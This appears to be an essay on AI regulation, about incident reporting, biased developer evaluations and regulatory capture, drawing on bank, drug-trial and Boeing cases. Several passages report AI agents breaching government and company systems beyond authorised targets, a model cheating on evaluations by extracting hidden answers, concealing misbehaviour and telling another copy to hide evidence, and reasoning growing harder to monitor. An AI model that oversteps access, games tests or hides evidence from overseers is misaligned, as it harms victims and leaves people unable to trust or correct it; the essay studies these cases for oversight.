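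On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

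Earlier notice would have let Services Australia close the flaw sooner, though it could not have prevented the intrusion. The agency shut down the portal less than six days after receiving the email. Had it been notified on August 12, it would have taken the portal offline by August 18 at the same pace, four weeks earlier than it did. During those weeks, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server that the agency was unaware of and other attackers might have found. Staff could also have started searching the server's logs for other intruders a month sooner.

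A legal deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened this delay, but not the 54 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's record of it. To shorten that period, OpenAI would have had to monitor its training runs more closely. Jason Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors them in real time, which allowed it to report another incident to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Regulators that want prompt warnings may need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

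OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. The company wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this and called the incident "low impact". But according to IT-Online's summary, OpenAI's later public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An early notice is still valuable when part of it is wrong, as long as officials keep checking the facts.

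Earlier in the same year as the Medicare breach, OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said afterwards that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). At the October hearing, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

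In November the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The reporting duties are not yet law, and the official review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

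### Does waiting for evidence favour industry?

Regulators who know too little could wait until they know more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took this position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Seventeen academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose acting on speculative estimates of catastrophe, because no past data exist to calibrate them.

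Casper and colleagues reply that delay is not neutral, because developers continue under the existing rules and keep control of much of the evidence while a government waits. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also compare statements about AI with a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the calls for more evidence are hard to tell apart. The resemblance is a fair warning about how an industry can use the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI, since people who asked for evidence of a risk that later proved small would have used the same words.

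The argument about how evidence is produced is more persuasive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down hazards, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A developer that follows this advice will produce less evidence of danger, however long the government waits. Evidence of safety can also mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

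Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including registration, risk assessments and incident reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents.

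Acting on little evidence can also do harm. A badly chosen threshold can outlast the technology it was meant for, and a needless ban deprives people of useful products. Process rules do less harm, but Casper and colleagues understate the burden some of them impose. They are probably right that requiring a company to register a model would at worst create unnecessary paperwork. Independent risk assessments are more expensive. Their answer to this objection is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most burdensome measures, but smaller rivals may struggle to afford them, and Stigler would have expected large firms to welcome such a rule. Demanding too many documents can also overwhelm an agency, as Wagner warned.

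The evidence a government needs should therefore depend on how much of a burden a rule would be if it turned out to be unnecessary. Registration and prompt incident reports are a small burden, and OpenAI's 29-day wait after recording the Medicare breach is a good reason to require the reports now. A government needs much stronger grounds to stop a company from releasing a model. Congress made a similar distinction for chemicals in 2016, when it let the EPA order tests without evidence of danger but still required a finding of unreasonable risk before a ban.

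## How do developers' reports become biased without anyone lying?

A developer's incident reports and test results can mislead a regulator even when every statement in them is true. The company may deliberately leave out unfavourable results. Its staff may misread the evidence in good faith because they already believe the model is safe, a form of confirmation bias. They may also choose a reasonable method, such as a one-hour limit on each task, that happens to produce a favourable result.

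These causes of bias need different remedies. Penalties work on people who know what they are leaving out, and so does assuming the worst about missing results, as the theory of disclosure recommends. Neither helps when a researcher sincerely believes a mistaken result. Someone who sees only the published score usually cannot tell which of these causes produced it.

### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews decades of psychological research on how people seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. Nickerson distinguishes people with this bias, who build a one-sided case without realising it, from a defence lawyer, who does so knowingly. He concedes that the distinction is hard to draw in practice.

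People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe, even when they have nothing to gain. In an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960, people saw three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and proposed other triplets to find the rule behind them. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only triplets that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. If the rule was "any increasing numbers", they heard "yes" every time and never learned that they were wrong. A critic, Wetherick, objected that a person might propose a triplet that fits one guess in order to rule out another. Wason's later analyses showed that some participants knew how to test a guess by trying to refute it, but many did not.

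A safety team can make the same mistake by testing its safeguards only against the attacks it built them to stop.

Expectations also change how people interpret what they see. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed she came from a wealthy background rated her ability above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

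Nickerson found no evidence against the old belief that the bias grows when people have a personal stake. Employees of an AI developer often have several, including shares in the company, a launch date to meet and pride in their work. But the experiments mostly used short, artificial tasks, so we cannot infer from them how large the bias is in a professional team with written protocols and critical colleagues.

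Nickerson explains part of the bias in terms of probability. An observation supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false, but people often consider only how likely it is when the belief is true. For example, a new model might fail all 20 tasks in a hacking test. A harmless model would do so 95% of the time, so the result looks like strong confirmation that the model is harmless. But if the testers gave it poor tools, a dangerous model might also fail all 20 tasks 60% of the time. If the chance that the model was dangerous was 20% before the test, it is still about 14% afterwards. With a better test, in which a dangerous model would fail all 20 tasks only 5% of the time, the chance would drop to about 1%.

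### Choosing the threat and running the test

A developer might want to know whether its new model could break into a company's network on its own. Its safety policy might require expensive safeguards if the model succeeds at half the tasks in a test.

The team first has to decide which threats to test for. Managers could deliberately leave out a threat they suspect would give a bad result. Sincere staff are more likely to test for the threats they already have in mind, often those that caused trouble most recently. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its new flagship model, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this 48% of the time without production safeguards and that Astra never did. This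 is a large improvement on a failure that had caused real harm, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody has yet seen.

Some choices in designing the test have little to do with anyone's beliefs about safety. Short tasks with a single right answer are cheap to run and easy to mark, but a real intrusion may take days and could follow many routes. A time limit the team sets to save money will also lower the score of a model that works slowly but well.

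The testers then try to draw out the model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation. How they do this can greatly affect the score, as a 2026 case shows. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. The model was tested with two different harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With that second harness, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

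ARC Prize considers both results legitimate. The first compares companies' models on equal terms, while the second measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer made for it.

OpenAI had argued for the second method in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper says that staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages as the record grew. When they turned on the two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The argument is good because customers use the model with those settings. A regulator worried about hackers should also want the set-up that gets the most out of a model, because hackers will look for it.

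However, OpenAI began this investigation because a score was disappointing, and it says a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark had turned out to have such a cause before. A low score is welcome in a test of dangerous abilities, so a team that would spend weeks finding out why its model did badly at puzzles may not ask why it did badly at hacking. If the threshold for extra safeguards had been 25% on a test like this, Sol would have been below it with one harness and above it with the other.

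The launch announcement also compared scores obtained with different settings. It set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, although OpenAI's July experiment had shown that Sol did far better with the other settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures without explanation.

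None of this proves that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. A footnote described Astra's set-up, though not Sol's. Any software developer can use the same settings, and ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. The case shows that a defensible choice of set-up can move a score by 37 points and that readers can easily overlook that choice.

### Scoring, stopping and writing up

Even an evaluator with no product to sell may have no neutral way to score a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated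 such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure gives a low score to a model that may be very good at breaking into things. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR published all three numbers and called none of them robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that judgement partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A developer with the same data could report only the 11.3-hour figure, describe its method accurately and leave the regulator unaware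 that the other figures existed. It would be hard to establish whether the developer had selected that figure deliberately or reported it out of habit.

The choice of scorer can matter as much as the scoring rule. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models lead. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and Anthropic noted that Claude models had made the ratings. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) gives some reason for caution. In that study, Claude models were often partial to Anthropic when discussing controversies about the company, and disclosed the conflict of interest in only a small fraction of samples.

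Rating research work is a different task, though, and it isn't obvious which way a loyal rater would lean. A high figure might impress investors, but it might also alarm regulators. Rater bias would also explain the level more easily than the rise. If the raters had doubled the true share every time, Claude's share would still have risen from under half a percent to 13% in six months. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its raters to get a particular answer, but the index shows that a company can publish an important measurement that nobody outside can yet check. People could check it by rating a sample of the same work themselves or by having another company's model rate it. *Corporate Loyalty* recommends that researchers who use AI for annotation on politically charged topics use models from more than one company, or none.

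Testers must also decide when to stop testing. They naturally look for a bug after an alarming result and move on after a reassuring one. If a model's true ability is exactly at the danger threshold, a single run will give an alarming result half the time. A team that accepts any reassuring run but repeats an alarming one up to twice, and reports the last run, will report danger only one time in eight, even if it had a sensible reason for every repeat. A team that decided in advance to run the test three times and report the majority result would report danger half the time.

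When developers advertise ability, the same habit pushes scores up. OpenAI states in its announcement that its figures are the highest scores at any level of reasoning effort. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar practice in its simulation of the AI market, where a developer's published score can rise after a new measurement but never fall. If six runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be almost 4 points too high on average. But part of the gain from trying several effort levels is real, because a model may do better when it reasons for longer.

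Finally, bias can enter when someone writes the report. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, a document that describes the model, and three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. The number of safety terms in a card depended mainly on which company wrote it and hardly at all on how many people used the model. Many cards included a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no account of how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. Counting terms is a crude measure, because a long safety section can describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a tool for displaying what developers have documented about their evaluations, and warns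 that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous test.

Missing details can make a figure impossible to interpret. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. It changed Astra's reported rate on a test of false claims from 4.2% to 2%, and later back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. The difference between the two rates would be about one answer on a 50-item test and 110 on a 5,000-item test. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. TNW thinks the changes mostly favoured Astra, but some helped Anthropic's models. An outside researcher said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

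Several small choices can together change the outcome of a test. Suppose the developer's model in the hacking test would succeed at 60% of the tasks under the best possible testing. If the choice of tasks, time limit, tools, scoring rule and number of repeats each lower the measured rate by a tenth, the result is 35%. The developer then reports that the model is well below the 50% threshold, though each choice looks reasonable on its own.

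### When the regulator reads the report

An official who reads the developer's report can add her own bias. If she already thinks the company is careful, she will tend to read an ambiguous result as reassuring, much as the viewers of the videotape saw what they expected to see in the child.

She may also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a weak hacking test lowered the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 14%. The company's conclusion that the model is safe rests on that same test. If she treats the conclusion as separate evidence of equal strength, she will lower her estimate again, to 9%.

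Nickerson describes two further findings that apply to people reading such reports. Baron found that many people rate one-sided arguments more highly than arguments that consider both sides. A developer that discusses the weaknesses of its tests may therefore make a worse impression than one that leaves them out. In other experiments, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert asked questions to which an extrovert would answer yes. People also tend to give answers that fit what the questioner seems to believe. An official who asks "Do your safeguards stop known attacks?" is therefore likely to hear that they do. She would learn more by asking which attacks got through last month.

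The bias can also work against the company. An official convinced that developers hide things may read a frank account of a failed test as proof of a cover-up elsewhere.

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how hard even candid findings can be to interpret. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that in some incidents at OpenAI it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and OpenAI had shared it. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

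Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the new evaluation, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks, and says Astra still appears to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex ones. The simplest explanation for the better behaviour may well be that OpenAI's training worked. But an official could have been reassured by either result, taking Sol's misconduct as proof that the monitoring works and Astra's good conduct as proof that the model is safe.

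METR avoided this bias by saying in June which later findings would worry it. Before a report arrives, officials can likewise write down which results would make them delay a release. They could also require the developer to include the strongest argument that its model is dangerous. In experiments that Nickerson cites, people who had given reasons only for their own view could produce reasons against it when explicitly asked.

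### Measured bias in drug trials and bank models

For most AI evaluations nobody knows the correct answer, so researchers cannot say how large the bias is. They can measure it better in fields where they can compare many studies or check predictions against what later happened.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 60% of other studies found that the product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely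 to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. There were too few papers to tell whether findings about harm also differed.

Ordinary quality checks did not explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to groups, following them up and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They did better at blinding, or keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. A sponsor can run a technically sound trial and still favour its product by testing it against a weak competitor or too low a dose of a good one. A regulator that only checks whether a developer ran its safety test correctly could miss the same kind of problem.

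Sponsorship may not cause the whole difference, because companies may fund trials of drugs that were already more promising. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern, though its evidence is not conclusive. It looked at 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be so high because highly cited trials are probably more successful than most. It made no clear difference whether only the company's own analysts handled the data.

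As a counter-example, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. One plausible reason is that a company needs to know if a drug works before spending heavily on human trials, while an academic benefits from a striking result. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. AI developers also need accurate tests for their own decisions, so their internal results may be less biased than what they write about those results.

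Banks offer a closer parallel, because they report their own risks to a regulator that uses the reports to decide how strict to be. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies a 2007 German reform that let large banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. A lower estimate meant that the bank needed less capital against the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. For a time, one bank's estimate for a firm might determine how much capital that bank needed, while another bank's estimate for the same firm did not.

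For the same firm in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22–29% lower where the estimate determined how much capital the bank needed. The gap was largest where banks had most to gain, for example at those short of capital. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The estimates were too low even though supervisors had approved the models.

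The evidence on intent is mixed. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a bank moved them to the new system, so staff do not seem to have systematically lowered them. The models performed worst on loans made after the reform. Yet banks charged more interest on average for loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce the capital they needed, though they accept that other explanations are possible.

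AI regulators could use a similar comparison. A developer wants high scores when it sells a model and low ones when it reports on danger, so officials can ask whether it used the same harness, time limits and number of attempts in both kinds of test. If the model had better tools for puzzles than for hacking tasks, the developer should have to explain why.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a legal version of this idea for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. If errors fall mostly on one side, the law would presume that the organisation must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. A regulator could apply the rule to a developer's past reports without proving intent. One mistake in the company's favour is weak evidence of bias, but if mistakes were equally likely to go either way, eight in a row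 would favour the company only once in 256 times.

### What damaging disclosures show

Developers do publish findings that hurt them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity evaluations, going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. OpenAI called Astra the world's most aligned model, and in the same announcement volunteered that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

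Such disclosures are evidence that companies don't suppress everything unfavourable. They are also more believable than reassurances because they are warnings, but some are commercially useful too. When OpenAI says that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework, it gives regulators a serious warning and also tells customers how capable the model is.

Officials cannot judge how much a company withholds by reading only what it publishes. They also need to know how many evaluations the company ran, how many of its logs it searched and how many incidents it found.

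A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers knows that the victim may discover the break-in and publish first, so its disclosure is weak evidence that it would also report an alarming test result that no outsider could discover. OpenAI's finding on monitoring and the internal incidents it shared with METR are better evidence of candour, because OpenAI could probably have kept them secret.

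An outside reviewer with access to the logs could estimate the reporting rate by searching them independently. If the reviewer found 20 incidents and the company had already reported 15 of them, the reporting rate would be about 75% for incidents that such a search can find. The rate could be much lower for incidents that leave little trace in the logs.

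## How do close ties change what regulators hear and ask?

Anyone who searches a developer's logs for unreported incidents has to spend time with its staff, and will learn things from them that a formal request would not reveal. An engineer may mention over lunch that the team cut a test short or that nobody trusts a certain monitoring tool, whereas the company's lawyers would answer a written question without volunteering anything more. But it is harder to press people one knows and likes, especially when one relies on their goodwill to learn more.

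Financial regulators have long experienced both effects. The CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry, says in *Corrupt or Collaborative* that firms know more than the officials who oversee them, so officials can't do their job without frequent contact. It adds that it is difficult to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

Close ties help the public only if the extra problems inspectors discover make up for their being less willing to act. Suppose a distant inspector discovers 30% of a company's serious problems and acts on 90% of those, so she deals with 27% of the total. An inspector with close ties might discover 70% and act on half of those, which comes to 35%. But if sympathy for the staff leads him to act on only a third of what he finds, he deals with 23%, and the public would be safer with the distant inspector.

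### What a supervisor gains by keeping quiet

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out what a legislature should do if a supervisor can profit from withholding what it learns. In their model, an agency supervises a monopoly firm, and Congress decides what to pay the firm. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. Congress sees only the total cost, which also depends on how hard the managers try to save money, so it can't tell whether a high cost comes from expensive technology or lazy management. The agency has the time and expertise to investigate, and it sometimes discovers which technology the firm has, but other times finds nothing.

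The agency can hide evidence, though it cannot invent it, and tell Congress that its investigation found nothing. Congress cannot disprove this because some investigations do find nothing. A firm with low-cost technology is willing to reward the agency for staying silent, since the firm can then collect payments meant for one with higher costs.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) listed ways a firm can reward its regulators. Bribes are feasible but uncommon. Officials more often hope for a later job in the industry, or value their friendships with people who work there. A firm can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or give money to politicians who have influence over it. A dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm more than a dollar, because a bribe risks prosecution and most officials value an expensive dinner at less than its price.

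Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to officials costs the firm $4. The firm can then offer officials at most $2.5 million in benefits. Congress can therefore get an honest report by paying the agency an extra $2.5 million whenever it produces evidence. The drawback is that taxpayers pay officials a bonus for doing their job.

Congress can also make silence less valuable. If it pays the firm a fixed price, the firm keeps every dollar it saves, so it has equally strong reasons to cut costs and to hide how low they could be. If Congress instead reimburses most of what the firm spends, silence might be worth only $4 million, and a bonus of $1 million would be enough, but the firm has less reason to cut costs. One of Laffont and Tirole's main conclusions is that the threat of capture pushes regulation towards these weaker incentives.

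A third remedy is to make the rewards harder to deliver, for instance by banning officials from taking jobs in the industry. If each dollar of benefit cost the firm $10, it could offer only $1 million's worth. Laffont and Tirole warn that such bans do harm where few people have the expertise for either job, and they cite the view that conflict-of-interest laws are nearly impossible to enforce except against flagrant offenders. Their companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), considers hearings at which watchdog groups can challenge a rule proposed by a regulator who sides with industry. How much the hearings help depends on how well the watchdogs do their work.

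Every remedy for capture has drawbacks, so the collusion that comes to light may be a small part of the harm capture causes. Laffont and Tirole call it the tip of the iceberg and think most of the harm comes from the rules meant to prevent collusion. An agency that forbids its inspectors to eat with engineers may avoid scandal, but its inspectors won't learn over a meal that the team cut a test short.

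Applying the second remedy to AI involves a tradeoff. If a developer may release a model only when it scores below a threshold on a single test, an official's silence about a high score could be worth billions of dollars to the developer. Safeguards that tighten gradually as the score rises would make silence less valuable, but they would also weaken the developer's incentive to stay below the threshold.

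Sharing information makes this kind of bargain easier, because a firm has to know what an inspector has found before it can pay for silence. Laffont and Tirole assume the firm knows this. *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, a later paper, lets this vary. In its model, whether the agency and the interest group share information determines how much capture is possible, and therefore how much discretion a legislature should leave to the agency.

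Laffont and Tirole treat the agency's chance of discovering the truth as fixed, so in their model close ties can change what officials report but not what they look for. In practice, an inspector who has come to trust a company may never ask for the damaging file, and would then have no evidence to conceal.

### Influence without a reward

Kwak explains how officials can come to trust an industry even when they have nothing to gain. Cultural capture has three channels, group identity, status and relationships, and they can overlap. For example, a regulator and a bank's lawyer may have gone to the same law school, the lawyer may earn several times as much, and their children may be in the same class.

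Experiments show that even arbitrary groups affect how people treat each other. When the Swiss army assigned trainee officers to platoons at random, the trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders. Bank regulators had stronger reasons to identify with bankers. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the two sides were largely the same people at different stages of their careers. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive from another office introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he took for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

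In another experiment, people offered more money to players who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz. People also imitate those they admire, especially when it is hard to learn for themselves. Before the financial crisis, bankers were rich and glamorous, and several Nobel laureates in economics favoured the kind of finance they practised. An official who couldn't follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between that model and an old rule. The rule treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, and everyone knew it was wrong. It was not foolish to side with the famous economists, which is why status is so hard to separate from merit.

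Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. In a study of supermarket cashiers, each cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could watch her from behind, but only if their shifts often overlapped. This pressure could in principle help consumer groups as much as banks, but few consumer groups can afford to visit an agency every month. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said in early 2011 that probably more than 90% of the agency's 475 meetings over five months had been with larger institutions or corporations.

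The experiments show that these influences exist among students, soldiers and cashiers. They did not measure how often such influences change a professional regulator's decision, and Kwak doesn't claim that they did. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he "completely" conceded that the effect is hard to identify, since every regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it. His comparison with the US Environmental Protection Agency suggests that an official's sense of identity can also protect the public, because people who want to work there often have strong views about the environment and expect one another to act on them.

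### Inside the banks and inside Boeing

The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, oversees many of the largest American banks and had teams of supervisors working inside them before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the supervisors had missed so much. Beim's report, based on interviews with staff, described supervisors who were afraid to contradict their superiors, weakened their findings by seeking consensus, and deferred too much to the banks. One employee said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Some supervisors believed that a gentle manner would get them more information, although the law already entitled them to it.

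This is the clearest description we have of close ties discouraging hard questions, but it consists of what employees remembered after a disaster, often about their colleagues. We can't tell from it which decisions a tougher team would have made differently.

Other failings can easily look like deference, as a later inquiry shows. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had recognised the risk years earlier but had not carried out the examinations its staff had planned or others had recommended. The inspector general blamed weak planning, poor coordination with another regulator and the loss of knowledge when a reorganisation replaced much of the team. Rotating supervisors is a standard remedy for capture, but here turnover made supervision worse.

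The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than the New York Fed and let Boeing employees do much of its work. Congress had long allowed such delegation because the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

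In September 2020, the US House transportation committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

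Other official reviewers were less critical of delegation itself. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. The panel wanted the FAA to be more involved and to have more specialists of its own. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective, and recommended improving it.

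These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Boeing's engineers had the expertise that the FAA lacked, and they also knew the crucial fact about the simulator test. But they worked for managers who stood to lose from bad news. Boeing already paid the engineers' salaries, so it did not need to promise them a future reward like the one in Laffont and Tirole's model. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies would at least have a different employer.

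### Do officials go easy on future employers?

There is good evidence that hoping for a job in the industry can make officials either more lenient or stricter. An official might ignore violations to please a future employer, or she might enforce the rules rigorously to show how well she understands them, since companies want to hire lawyers and engineers who know what a tough regulator will ask.

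In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, some of whom later join firms that file patent applications. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other potential employers. Later patents cited these patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring, which is hard to explain by expertise alone, because an examiner's knowledge of patent law should not vary with a firm's need for staff.

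In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had tended to pursue their cases more aggressively. But the researchers found some signs of leniency in subgroups where they thought it most likely.

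*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large sample of public CVs to trace moves between banking regulators and private employers, and compares these moves with enforcement in each state. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired regulators as a reward for leniency, we would expect fewer moves at those times. The pattern better fits what Lucca and colleagues call regulatory schooling, in which banks pay for knowledge of the rules. But a pattern across states and years can't show how any individual treated a future employer. Schooling also carries a risk of its own, because officials who will later sell their knowledge of the rules benefit if the rules are complicated.

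The results may differ because future employers can see more of a trial lawyer's work than of a patent examiner's. A trial lawyer shows her skill in open court, and a law firm that defends companies will want to hire her if she wins. Few people notice a patent examiner's many decisions, except the firm that filed the application. If this explanation is right, AI evaluators who publish their findings will have better incentives than those who settle matters in private, because future employers can judge them on their skill instead of on past favours.

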